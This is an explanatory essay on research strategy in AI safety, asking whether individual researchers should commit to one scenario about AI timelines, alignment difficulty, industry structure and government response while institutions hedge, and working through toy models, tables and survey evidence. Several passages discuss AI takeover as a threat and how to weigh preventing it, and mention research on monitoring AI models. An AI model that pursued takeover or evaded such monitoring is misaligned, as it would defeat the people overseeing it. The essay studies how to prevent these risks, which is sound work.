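# Should individual AI safety researchers commit to one scenario while institutions hedge across many?

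## Committing, hedging, and who is choosing

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. They have to plan without knowing when the most capable systems will arrive, how hard it will be to make those systems do what their developers intend, or who will build them. Different scenarios call for different work, and nobody can do all of it. One proposal is for each researcher to pick one scenario and work as though it were true, while laboratories, funders and the field as a whole make sure that somebody is working on the others.

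A researcher starting out at the end of 2026 could join a team that tests ways of monitoring current AI models, and have something useful to show within two years. Or she could start a doctorate and use it to open a new line of research, which might help nobody until 2033. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, lists both doctorates and new research fields among slow projects that can have large benefits. The better choice seems to depend on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. If it arrives in 2029, she would still be working on her doctorate. But if it arrives in 2040, the monitoring methods of 2028 may be long out of date, and the field may badly need the research she never started.

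tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, works through a smaller version of the same choice. A two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, makes someone 40% more effective in each later year. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the degree makes no difference: five years at 1.4 equal seven years at 1. Spread the arrival date over many years and the degree wins narrowly. But tlevin then weights each period by how many important decisions about AI fall in it and by how much one person can affect them, which puts 44% of the weight before 2029 and 43% between 2029 and 2036. The degree forfeits the 44 and earns 1.4 times the 43, about 60 points against 87 for starting work at once. tlevin admits that the multipliers behind these weights may be quite wrong. Still, the person and the degree are the same in every version of the sum. Only the assumptions about the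 world have moved.

A scenario is a description of how AI development might go, specific enough to change which work is useful. "AI will become very powerful" does not qualify, because it doesn't help a new researcher choose what to work on. Committing to a scenario means choosing work for its value if that scenario is true, without necessarily believing that it is likely. Hedging means dividing effort, or choosing work, so that the effort has some value in several scenarios. A portfolio is the combined distribution of a group's effort across scenarios and approaches. A person, a laboratory or a whole field can commit or hedge, and much of the confusion about hedging comes from not saying which of them is choosing.

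### How AI scenarios differ

The arrival date matters because projects take different amounts of time to produce results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, sketches three worlds, in which AI systems take over all of AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very probably reaches that point first, and governments have done little. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth more in that world than in the later ones. In the 2045 world, China is about as likely as the United States to lead, and both outreach to students and the slow work of building up safety research in China have had time to produce senior researchers. Nobody can settle the date before planning, since Ord's 80% range for transformative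 AI runs from three years to a hundred.

The right bet also depends on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes the AI company Anthropic as placing the difficulty anywhere from "very easy to impossible". If alignment is easy, it makes sense for researchers to refine existing training methods and focus on people who misuse AI. If it is close to impossible, the valuable work is producing evidence strong enough to make developers stop. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* adds that strategies that are necessary in an easy world can be dangerous in a hard one. For example, building a more capable model to study its safety would be sensible if present methods keep working but reckless if they fail. So a bet on the wrong scenario can do harm as well as waste a career,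 and a portfolio of opposed bets may partly cancel itself out. The evidence on difficulty is mixed. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says it is increasingly unlikely that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces a dangerous system by itself, but still raises concerns about later training that rewards models for results in long real-world tasks.

Scenarios also differ in whether one developer leads or many compete. If one project dominates, its internal safety plan and stopping its leaders from using the technology to seize power both matter a great deal. If a dozen developers compete, a safety method that needs many resources may go unused even if it works well, so methods that need few resources and common standards become more valuable. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah,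 Irpan and colleagues (2025) call for broad agreement on standards because competitive pressure could otherwise reduce safety at every developer.

Government response is the dimension mapped in the most detail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts about 400 research questions by four possible responses. Governments might build the means to halt AI development worldwide and then use them, the United States might race ahead with a national project, regulators might continue to regulate AI companies lightly, or rival states might hold one another back by threatening sabotage. A researcher preparing for a worldwide halt studies how inspectors could track specialised chips, while one preparing for a national project asks how its managers would notice that their strategy had become too dangerous.

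Three dates, three grades of difficulty, two industry structures and four government responses would make 72 combinations. Many of these are not very coherent, because the dimensions are linked. A later date, for example, gives governments more time to get involved and new companies more time to overtake the current leaders. But even the dozen or so that remain are too many for one person to cover by dividing up a working week.

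### Believing, acting and being stuck

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. But people can also prepare for an early date without expecting it. Shah and colleagues say only that they find powerful AI by 2030 plausible, yet they favour safety measures that engineers could apply quickly to today's systems, because being unprepared for it would do so much harm.

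Ord has done the reverse. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have its effect, and that there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving in that time. A book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have if there were no risk of AI arriving first, and he now thinks he was too quick to rule out writing another. An author who wrote a book on this reasoning would be committing to later arrival while still considering early arrival a real danger.

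Committing to one scenario is different from being unable to leave it, and an argument for the first is not an argument for the second. Leaving is harder for someone whose skills transfer badly, who is bound by a contract, or who is publicly known for a particular claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, began in 2000 and built its name on technical alignment research and on growing the field. Few organisations had committed more strongly, but in 2023 it began shifting its focus to policy and communications. The new researcher's monitoring job will end in 2028 whether or not she wants to leave, whereas abandoning a doctorate in its fourth year would leave her without a degree.

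### Two ways to hedge

She could hedge by splitting her time between monitoring and the slower research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends this kind of split for a whole research programme. In the short term, the programme would build a guardrail that estimates how badly a user's request could turn out. Alongside that, it would pursue more ambitious work, so that the best available result is ready whenever it is needed. A programme with many staff may lose little by dividing its effort this way, but a single researcher loses the extra output that comes from putting all her effort into one line of work.

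A researcher could also hedge by working full time on something useful in many scenarios. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish government policies that suit many scenarios from those that suit only some. The ability to evaluate AI systems is worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, while a wait-and-see policy on displaced workers makes sense only if it arrives late. A researcher who chooses broadly useful work keeps her focus, but she may give up a narrower project that would have been worth far more in one particular scenario. Such work may also come too late. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest timelines, many of the preparations they recommend may not mature soon enough to be useful.

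It also matters which dimension a hedge covers, because every piece of work probably commits to an assumption on some dimension. *Enough about AI timelines* urges people to choose work that is robust to when advanced AI arrives. Its example is the campaign to pause AI, since the demand does not depend on exactly how advanced the technology is. But *Foundational Beliefs* points out that a treaty to pause AI is not a realistic option if the United States and China are at war, so a pause campaigner who has hedged on dates is still committed to an assumption about how governments will respond. Google DeepMind's quick-to-apply measures also hedge on dates, but they rely on the assumption that AI capabilities will not jump discontinuously.

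### Four arrangements

If every researcher hedges by alternating between monitoring and theory, the field will have something to offer whether transformative AI comes early or late, but nobody will have given either problem full attention. If everyone instead hedges by choosing work that is robust across scenarios, plenty of people will advocate rules that force AI companies to be more open, but nobody will design the inspection scheme for a treaty, which *Foundational Beliefs* calls vital in some futures and irrelevant in others.

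Researchers who each commit to one scenario could all choose the same one. In AI safety, the most likely version is a field that does only work that produces results within a year or two. Ord rejects blanket advice to work this way in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026). He argues that a five-year project might lose 20% or even half of its expected value because AI could arrive first, and still be a much better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good. A field that followed the advice strictly would do well in 2028, but in 2038 it would lack the institutions and theories that take a decade to build.

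Under the original proposal, individuals commit to different scenarios and the group hedges. Ord compares this to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan for an early eruption and earthworks to divert the lava from a late one, but the same engineer doesn't have to work on both. According to the interview's summary of his view, governments and the safety community should make sure somebody covers each plausible timeframe, so that individuals don't have to hedge. A laboratory can do the same on a smaller scale. According to *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wants its research to cover scenarios ranging from those where safety is easy to those where it is extremely difficult, and a team inside it can spend years on one of them.

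The last arrangement is the reverse, with institutions committing and individuals hedging. Barnett and Scher come close to describing such an institution. They give most of their agenda to a worldwide halt and judge that all the other paths carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, though they list questions for those paths, including how to get off them. *aog's Shortform* describes two broad clusters in the field, one around MIRI and the campaign groups that want to pause or stop AI, and the other around laboratories and research groups that work on practical safety techniques. An individual can hedge between such camps by keeping general skills and switching when the evidence changes. The spread of effort then depends mainly on which institutions exist and who funds them. If they all commit to the same scenario, the field is committed to it too, however versatile its researchers are.

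### Why an investor's reasons do not carry over

Hedging is prudent for an investor because a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. Suppose a gamble pays 1.5 or 0.5 with equal odds, and a safe alternative pays 0.9. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, as is commonly assumed, the gamble is worth only about 0.87 (the square root of 1.5 × 0.5) to someone who owns nothing else. That person is right to take the safe 0.9, even though the gamble pays 1 on average.

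Suppose the same numbers describe the output of one researcher among a thousand, whose colleagues produce 999 between them however her gamble turns out. She cares about the total. Even if the value of that total also rises only logarithmically, her gamble changes the total by just 0.05%, and the curve is almost straight over so small a range. The gamble is now worth 0.9999 to her, and she should take it. She may spend seven years on work that comes too late, but the world would hardly be worse off for her taking the risk.

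The catch in "however her gamble turns out" is that researchers who bet on the same scenario do well or badly together. If transformative AI comes early, everyone who bet on its coming late does badly. Suppose the other 999 have all taken the gamble she is considering, so that the total will be about 1,500 or about 500. An extra unit of output is then worth three times as much in the bad case as in the good one, and the safe option is worth a fifth more than joining them. But the opposite gamble, which pays 1.5 exactly when theirs pay 0.5, is worth two thirds more than joining them. Concern for a shared outcome is therefore a reason for the group to diversify, and on these numbers she helps most by betting against her colleagues.

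A funder that pays for much of the field cannot reason like a lone researcher, because its bets make up a large part of the total. Researchers have private interests as well as shared ones. The 80,000 Hours summary mentions people who dread regretting years spent on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete, and replies that feeling like a "chump" does not mean the decision was wrong in expectation. The loss is real to the person who bears it, and a secure contract might soften it, but it is not evidence about whether the work was well chosen.

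### What the evidence has to settle

All this leaves open whether a field of specialists would do better than a field of hedgers. That depends on how large the returns to focus are, how quickly the marginal contribution of one more researcher falls as more people work on a scenario, and how much spillover there is, meaning the value that work aimed at one scenario keeps if another turns out to be true. It also depends on whether people can act on a scenario for years without coming to believe it, and still leave when the evidence turns against it, and on whether researchers who follow credit, salaries and friends spread out across scenarios or cluster in a few.

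The remaining questions about institutions are whether one organisation can pursue opposed strategies at once, and whether anyone can see the whole portfolio well enough to correct it. The second is doubtful at present. Ord suspects that the people already working on AI risk are betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, but he isn't sure, because the full portfolio is hard to know. tlevin, who gives early arrival much more weight than Ord does, is not convinced that the field's present spread of effort is far wrong.

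## Why divided specialists can beat a field of hedgers

The case for dividing the work has four premises. A person who puts all her effort into one line of research produces more than someone who splits it. The more effort a scenario already has, the less an extra researcher adds there. Researchers care about how the whole group does, not just about their own success. And they can see roughly what everyone else is working on. If these premises hold, each researcher should specialise, and the group will still end up spread across scenarios.

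Owen Cotton-Barratt (2017), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early version of the argument in a talk about AI timelines. He thought most projects should have one main scenario in mind, partly because this makes people check that their plans would be useful in some possible world. Meanwhile, the community would discuss how likely each scenario is, how much good a given effort would do if it came true, and how quickly the returns diminish. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) applied similar reasoning to technical assumptions. MIRI's research, though somewhat controversial, was useful to the field because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. On that view, judging a project requires knowing what other groups are working on.

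### Why people specialise and groups spread out

A researcher who works on monitoring for half the week still has to follow the monitoring literature, keep her software running and stay in touch with the people who might use her results. These tasks take almost as much time as they would if she worked on monitoring full time, so she has less than half as much time left for research. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* makes a similar point about software companies, where a team of specialists does better than one person who learns design, engineering and marketing. It predicts that a community of well-placed specialists will achieve much more in the long run than a community of generalists. But it has no measurements to support this, and it recommends only a step or two more specialisation than people would otherwise choose.

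*Sentient welfare across three futures* goes further, claiming in a footnote that a person in most fields can work more than 80,000 hours before extra effort starts to yield less. That is forty years of full-time work, so on this view hardly anyone would specialise too much. The footnote cites no evidence for the figure.

Both sources are about expertise in a subject, which is different from commitment to a scenario. Someone who understands how neural networks represent information could be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2029 or 2040. The benefits of focus are a reason to commit to a scenario only when different scenarios call for different work, as they do for the new researcher choosing between a monitoring job and a doctorate.

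As more of a group takes up one line of work, each extra person eventually adds less. People tend to pick the most promising projects first, so later arrivals get less promising ones or duplicate what others have done. 80,000 Hours thinks the first $10 million spent on alignment research probably does more good than an increase from $100 million to $110 million. It also guesses that even if everyone in a community agreed about priorities, only about 40% of them should work on the most effective problem.

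A little algebra shows how these two premises fit together. Let a be the amount that one full-time researcher would add to the field's overall chance of success by working on an early-arrival scenario, after allowing for the probability that the scenario is true. Let b be the same for a late-arrival scenario. One person among a hundred barely changes a or b, so she can treat them as fixed. Now suppose that a person who gives a share x of her time to a scenario contributes x^1.5 there, so that half her time produces about 0.35 of a full-time contribution. Her total is

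a × x^1.5 + b × (1 − x)^1.5

This is always highest when x is either 0 or 1, so she specialises. If a and b are equal, for example, splitting her time evenly adds only 71% of what she would add by working on either scenario alone. But a falls as more people join the early-arrival scenario, and b falls as more people join the other one. Researchers who care about the total keep choosing whichever is higher until the two are equal. At that point the field is divided between the scenarios, with each researcher working on only one.

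### A hundred researchers and two scenarios

The numbers in this example are invented. A field has 100 researchers. Transformative AI will arrive early with probability 0.4 (the short scenario) or late with probability 0.6 (the long scenario). If the field has put E units of effective effort into the scenario that turns out to be true, its chance of success is 1 − exp(−E/50). A full-time specialist contributes one unit to her scenario, and someone who splits her time contributes x^1.5 units to each scenario, where x is the fraction of her time she spends on it, as above. The first 50 units give a 63% chance of success, and the next 50 add 23 percentage points.

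With 40 short specialists and 60 long specialists, the overall chance of success is

0.4 × (1 − exp(−40/50)) + 0.6 × (1 − exp(−60/50)) ≈ 0.64

No other split of specialists does better. If the researchers all hedge in the same way, they do best by giving about 30% of their time to the short scenario. That produces about 16 units of effort for the short scenario and 59 for the long one, so the field loses a quarter of its potential output.

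| Arrangement | Success if short | Success if long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 short specialists, 60 long | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 20 short specialists, 80 long | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Everyone hedges, 30% short and 70% long | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Everyone commits to the long scenario | 0 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 80 short specialists, 20 long | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Everyone commits to the short scenario | 0.86 | 0 | 0.35 |

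A field that commits entirely to the more likely scenario does slightly worse than a field of hedgers. Commitment helps only if researchers commit to different scenarios. When everyone is working on the long scenario, the first person to switch to the short one contributes about five times as much as she would by staying, even though the short scenario is less likely.

The split doesn't have to be exact. With 20 short specialists, the field still reaches 0.61. Any number from 2 to 78 beats the best that identical hedgers can do, but reversing the split to 80 short specialists does not.

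The example also shows why researchers' motives matter. If each of them mainly wants to have backed the right scenario, they will probably all choose the long one and end up at 0.52, though competition for credit might lead some to choose another.

Researchers who care about the total can also make the wrong choice if they misjudge what others are doing. *PSA*, a forum post on how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, says people often assume that a large fraction of the AI safety community does so. Someone who believes this may conclude that the problem has enough people. Similarly, if the field is split 80/20 but everyone believes it is split 40/60, nobody sees a reason to move.

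Too much responsiveness can be as bad as too little. If all 100 researchers start on the long scenario, and each notices that the short one is worth five times as much, they might all switch at once and end up with a result of 0.35. If each instead chose the short scenario with a probability of 0.4, the split would usually be within ten people of the ideal, and the average result would be about 0.64, even if nobody could see what the others chose. So the fourth premise may be stronger than necessary. Rough agreement about the target would be enough, though the researchers would still need a way to reach it.

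### Changing the numbers

The advantage of specialists depends heavily on the exponent of 1.5. If a person contributes x instead of x^1.5, a hundred people who each spend 40% of their time on the short scenario produce the same 40 and 60 units as the specialists. If the exponent is 0.8, perhaps because a second topic keeps people fresh and gives them ideas for the first, hedgers win by 0.69 to 0.64.

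With an intermediate exponent of 1.1, the best hedgers reach 0.615. They lose to specialists who split 40/60 but narrowly beat the 0.611 of specialists who split 20/80. So if returns to focus are modest, a field of hedgers who get the proportions about right can beat a field of specialists who get them wrong. Nobody seems to have measured the exponent for AI safety researchers, and it very likely differs between areas such as mathematics and policy advice.

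Spillover between scenarios also changes the result. Suppose each unit of effort on one scenario also counts as half a unit on the other. The 40/60 split now gives 0.78, and putting everyone on the long scenario gives 0.77. Once spillover passes about 80%, the whole field might as well work on the more likely scenario. Splitting one's week is still a mistake because it wastes the returns to focus, but there is much less need for different people to commit to different scenarios.

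Spillover can also be negative. Cotton-Barratt imagines someone who responds to the possibility of imminent AI by telling everyone it is definitely coming in five years. If it takes twenty-five, many people will have stopped listening by year fifteen. In the example, the 40/60 split falls from 0.64 to 0.60 if each short specialist cancels out a quarter of a unit of long-scenario effort. A researcher can commit to one scenario and still avoid actions that would be harmful in the others, as Cotton-Barratt recommends.

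This argument works better against people who hedge by splitting their time than against people who work full time on something useful in both scenarios. Cotton-Barratt thinks choosing generically useful work is a bad strategy, because people notice some of the best opportunities only when they picture a concrete situation. Picturing the shortest timelines, they might go to the people who could soon have influence and ask what help they need. But in the example with 100 researchers, if all of them do generic work, they beat the 40/60 specialists as long as each contributes more than 0.51 units to each scenario, which is just over half of what a specialist contributes to their own. The ability to evaluate AI systems, which Sarma and colleagues recommend for both early and late arrival, could well be that valuable in both scenarios. A plan for an international inspection scheme probably isn't,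 because it is worth so little in worlds without a treaty.

The assumption that returns diminish can also fail, because some projects need a critical mass of effort. If 80 units of effort guaranteed success in a scenario and anything less achieved nothing, the 40/60 split would fail in both scenarios, while putting everyone on the long scenario would succeed 60% of the time. A small field facing problems like this should concentrate its effort and leave some scenarios uncovered until it grows.

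### Caution about the shared outcome

Even if a lone researcher has little reason to be cautious, the group might want to be. If success means a catastrophe doesn't happen, 0.64 is the probability of avoiding it, and a more cautious group would rank the arrangements in the same order. But if success comes in degrees, a cautious group may dislike doing much worse in one scenario than in the other.

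Even the most cautious group possible, which cares only about its result in the worse scenario, would move only ten people from the long scenario to the short one. With 50 specialists on each, it would reach 0.63 in both scenarios, compared with 0.51 if everyone split their time evenly. So this group, too, has no reason to want its members to split their time.

### Research that doesn't combine

The example assumes that forty researchers produce forty times as much as one. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that alignment research works like this. He suspects that it needs a lot of serial time because its researchers don't "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled people doesn't get the job done in a quarter of the time. Newcomers with a promising vision of how to solve the problem usually set off in a new direction. In his view, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research programme and Paul Christiano's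 have no synergy, and adding John Wentworth doesn't really speed up either. Like-minded colleagues and operational support might make one of these people about twice as fast. Soares says he has tried several ways to get research leaders to work in the same direction, and failed.

He illustrates the worry with a deliberately crude model in which every vision would succeed, but only after 30 years of study along its own path. A hundred visionaries would then finish no sooner than one working alone.

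The 100-researcher example can accommodate part of this criticism. The formula 1 − exp(−E/50) is almost exactly the chance that at least one of E independent attempts succeeds, if each has a 2% chance. Researchers in the example don't have to build on each other's work, but their attempts do have to fail independently. If forty research programmes rest on the same mistaken assumption about how future AI systems will work, they are closer to one attempt than to forty. This is a reason to vary the approaches within each scenario as well as the scenarios.

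Soares's conclusion about time depends on all the paths being equally long, and he agrees that they aren't. If the time to success averages 30 years but varies widely, following an exponential distribution, one programme has a 15% chance of succeeding within five years, while ten independent programmes have an 81% chance that at least one does. Nobody knows in advance which path is short, so it makes sense for people to split up to search and then move to whichever direction starts to look best.

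However, parallel attempts can't reduce the minimum time a path takes. If every path takes at least ten years, no number of programmes can succeed within five. Specialists in an early-arrival scenario would have to abandon such paths for work that needs fewer sequential steps, such as applying existing techniques.

Serial work also makes focus more valuable. Suppose two research programmes each need six years of full-time work, and neither is useful until it is finished. Two specialists who start in January 2027, one on each programme, will finish both by the start of 2033. Two hedgers who each give half their time to each programme, and who can't speed each other up, won't finish either until 2039. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, only the specialists' work will be finished. So although Soares's claim weakens the assumption that effort adds up, it strengthens the case against splitting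 one's time.

The case for dividing researchers among scenarios can weaken when a few approaches are enormously better than the rest and only the best result matters. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model of such lopsided outcomes, the expected value of the best of n attempts grows roughly as n^(1/α), where α is above 1 and is lower when the extremes are more extreme. If α is just above 1, the hundredth attempt adds nearly as much as the tenth. Returns then hardly diminish, so researchers have much less reason to leave the most promising scenario.

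### AI agents and the cost of a second line of work

AI systems that carry out research tasks might change both how much researchers gain from focusing on one project and how much calendar time their work needs. If a researcher can hand most of a project to an AI agent, a second project may take her little extra effort. According to a comment on *Sentient welfare across three futures*, an early-arrival scenario might have little calendar time but a great deal of thinking time, supplied by automated researchers. Foundational work that now looks too slow for that scenario could then be useful in it.

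So far, AI seems to save scientists nearly seven hours a week, the average reported by more than 600 scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They reported putting most of that time back into research and getting more insights from other fields, which should make it easier to work on two things at once.

But AI doesn't speed up all of the work equally. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. These are the scientists' own estimates,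 and frequent users of AI may be overrepresented because the researchers recruited participants through online panels.

Someone with a long list of untested ideas has little use for another research programme, and seven hours is not much time to run one. Under the x^1.5 rule, a researcher who works 40 hours a week on her main project and spends seven more on a second scenario would contribute about 0.07 units to the second. If the rule also holds beyond 40 hours, the same seven hours would add 0.27 units to her main project.

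Full automation would be a different matter. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how close it was in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each, and graphics processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments, and they reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments. But both of their papers were clear rejects, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

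How the agents failed matters for whether one person could use them to pursue several lines of research. One agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and comparing three methods. It stopped exploring after five hours, having got mildly positive results from the first method and ignored the other two. The other agent dropped each of its initial hypotheses after weak experiments and settled on a negative result. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of budget can't explain why they explored so little.

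Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models may well do better. On this evidence, though, agents have made it much easier to carry out a research plan, but it still takes a person who knows the subject well to decide which plan is worth carrying out and when to drop it, and that knowledge is a large part of what researchers gain by focusing.

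The effort of hedging has therefore probably fallen most where progress can be scored on a fixed measure. Kirgis and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents beat expert humans at such tasks, including using weaker AI models to train stronger ones, a standard testbed for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. A researcher could plausibly run such a project alongside her main work. She would find it harder to develop a theory of what makes an AI system trustworthy this way, because she and her agents would have no score for measuring their progress.

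Agents could also make researchers' commitments more alike. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring new directions, the scientists often asked the model to suggest what to investigate. If many people in a small field ask similar models the same question, they may well get similar answers. The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey also reported a tilt towards safer questions.

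Some evidence suggests that AI narrows research. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. Most of this AI was older machine learning, and its users tended to move towards subjects with plenty of data.

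AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to have had the opposite effect. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. AlphaFold provided information where there had been none, so it may have drawn people towards neglected subjects for the same reason that other tools drew them away.

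None of these studies looked at AI safety researchers. But in the 100-researcher example, dividing people between scenarios helps more than a fairly large increase in their output. If AI tools made everyone 50% more productive but also led them all to work on the long scenario, the field's chance of success would be 0.57. With a 40/60 split and no tools, it would be 0.64.

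## Choosing which scenario to work on

A researcher who has decided to commit still has to pick a scenario, and the most likely one isn't always the best to work on. She should compare scenarios by multiplying the probability of each by her leverage in it, meaning how much good her effort does if it comes true. In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, Ord breaks down a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's figures implied a 28% chance of transformative AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. The next term is the most likely of these periods, though there is a 65% chance that AI arrives in one of the others. If a researcher could do twice as much good in the current-term scenario as in the next-term one, she should work on the current term, because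 2 × 28 is more than 35. If she could also do three times as much good in the latest scenario as in the next-term one, she should work on that instead, because 3 × 24 is more than either.

### Kidd's procedure

Ryan Kidd, who was helping to run the MATS training programme for new safety researchers, stated this idea early on in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, written when AGI in 2023 still seemed possible. He had noticed newcomers becoming convinced that AGI would arrive soon and probably end in disaster, then dropping everything else to work on projects that might help in time. He thought many of them lacked the experience to contribute much that soon.

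So he sometimes gave them an exercise. Write down how likely you think AGI is in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042. For each year, write the plan you would follow if you were certain of it. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe, weight that by your credence in the year, and work towards the plan with the highest score. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that makes a quantity largest.)

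This version of the exercise is for the researcher choosing between a monitoring job and a doctorate. It uses later years and invented scores, and adds a third plan, spending many years founding a new research field.

| Plan | If 2030 (40%) | If 2035 (35%) | If 2045 (25%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring job | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.15 |
| Doctorate | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2.75 |
| New research field | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2.35 |

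If the researcher follows Kidd's instructions literally, she credits each plan only in the year it is meant for. The scores would be 1.2 for the job, 1.75 for the doctorate and 2.0 for the new field, so she would pick the new field, which is the plan for the least likely date. If she also counts each plan's value in the other years, the doctorate scores highest. It stays ahead until she thinks 2030 is more likely than not, assuming that 2035 and 2045 keep their relative odds.

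Kidd put a "~" in his title because he didn't mean the rule to be strict. He suggests that people who are risk averse about their own impact blend the three plans, and notes that some projects ready to start today are also good training for later research. He advises people to revisit their plans often and to be wary of adjusting their credences to justify a plan they already like. He also asks them to consider what would happen to the field if everybody followed his advice. One commenter worried that everyone would do a doctorate, leaving the field with less research in the meantime.

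Other commenters thought newcomers would get the scores wrong. One wrote that some people had made useful contributions within their first year, and that being one of 300 researchers in a field seems more useful than being one of 1,500. Another said that people who expect to have no impact if AI comes soon often overlook governance and outreach. Small corrections like these can change which option scores highest. If the monitoring job scored 5 instead of 3 in the 2030 column, it would overtake the doctorate.

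One objection to committing to a single scenario is that a plan also determines what a person learns. Someone who plans as if the 2042 scenario were certain has no reason to choose work that would test it. Revisiting her plan every six months won't help much if the plan gives her no new evidence about timelines or her own abilities.

This could reverse the result in the table. Suppose two years in the monitoring job would show her whether AI will arrive by 2030, and she could start the doctorate then if it won't. Taking the job first is better than going straight to the doctorate if starting late keeps more than about 56% of the doctorate's value. So she should compare sequences of plans, as another commenter suggested, and not just single plans.

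How long to keep exploring is hard to determine. One commenter tried a rule from the mathematics of choosing among candidates who appear one at a time, which is to spend about the first 37% of the available time looking. If AGI is 15 years away, that gives five or six years. But counting earlier work as a software engineer left the commenter about three more years, and also counting a computer science degree left less than one.

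### What a rescued future is worth

Kidd's exercise scores plans by how much they reduce the chance of catastrophe. In their January 2026 note on leverage for Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill add that preventing an AI takeover is worth more in some scenarios than in others. It achieves less if a small group would seize power anyway, or if a war would wreck civilisation. They therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future without a takeover, which they estimate for each of the note's three worlds (2027, 2035 and 2045).

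Each of them guessed the probability of four good outcomes. The first is that no group of fewer than twenty people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources. The second is that no pandemic, war or similar catastrophe does lasting damage. The third is that enough people with sufficiently good values have power. The fourth is that those people avoid locking in their mistakes and manage to strike bargains with people who have other values. For 2027, Taylor gave these 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 21%. Her figures for 2035 multiply to 27%.

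MacAskill's results were much lower, at 0.044 and 0.068, mainly because he gave good enough values a probability of 16% in the 2027 case. But only the ratio between the two cases matters for choosing a scenario, and Taylor's and MacAskill's ratios are closer. The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case on Taylor's numbers, and 54% more on MacAskill's. So someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer the 2027 scenario if she could reduce it there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

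The rule doesn't account for how likely each scenario is, as the note makes clear. A researcher who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one has to double the threshold, to between 2.6 and 3 points.

For 2045, the note gives 0.14 for Taylor and 0.043 for MacAskill, which makes the 2035 future worth 58% to 93% more. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, which would lower the top of that range to 75%.) Taylor's reasoning about power shows why the middle date comes out best. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over everyone else, with a 22% risk that a coup follows. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with a 50% risk that extreme concentration of power follows. The combined risk is about 24%. For 2035, the American coup risk drops to 10% and the total is about 20%. For 2045, she considers China more likely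 to lead, and the total rises to about 27%. Someone who disagrees with these judgements about China has little reason to accept the low value for 2045.

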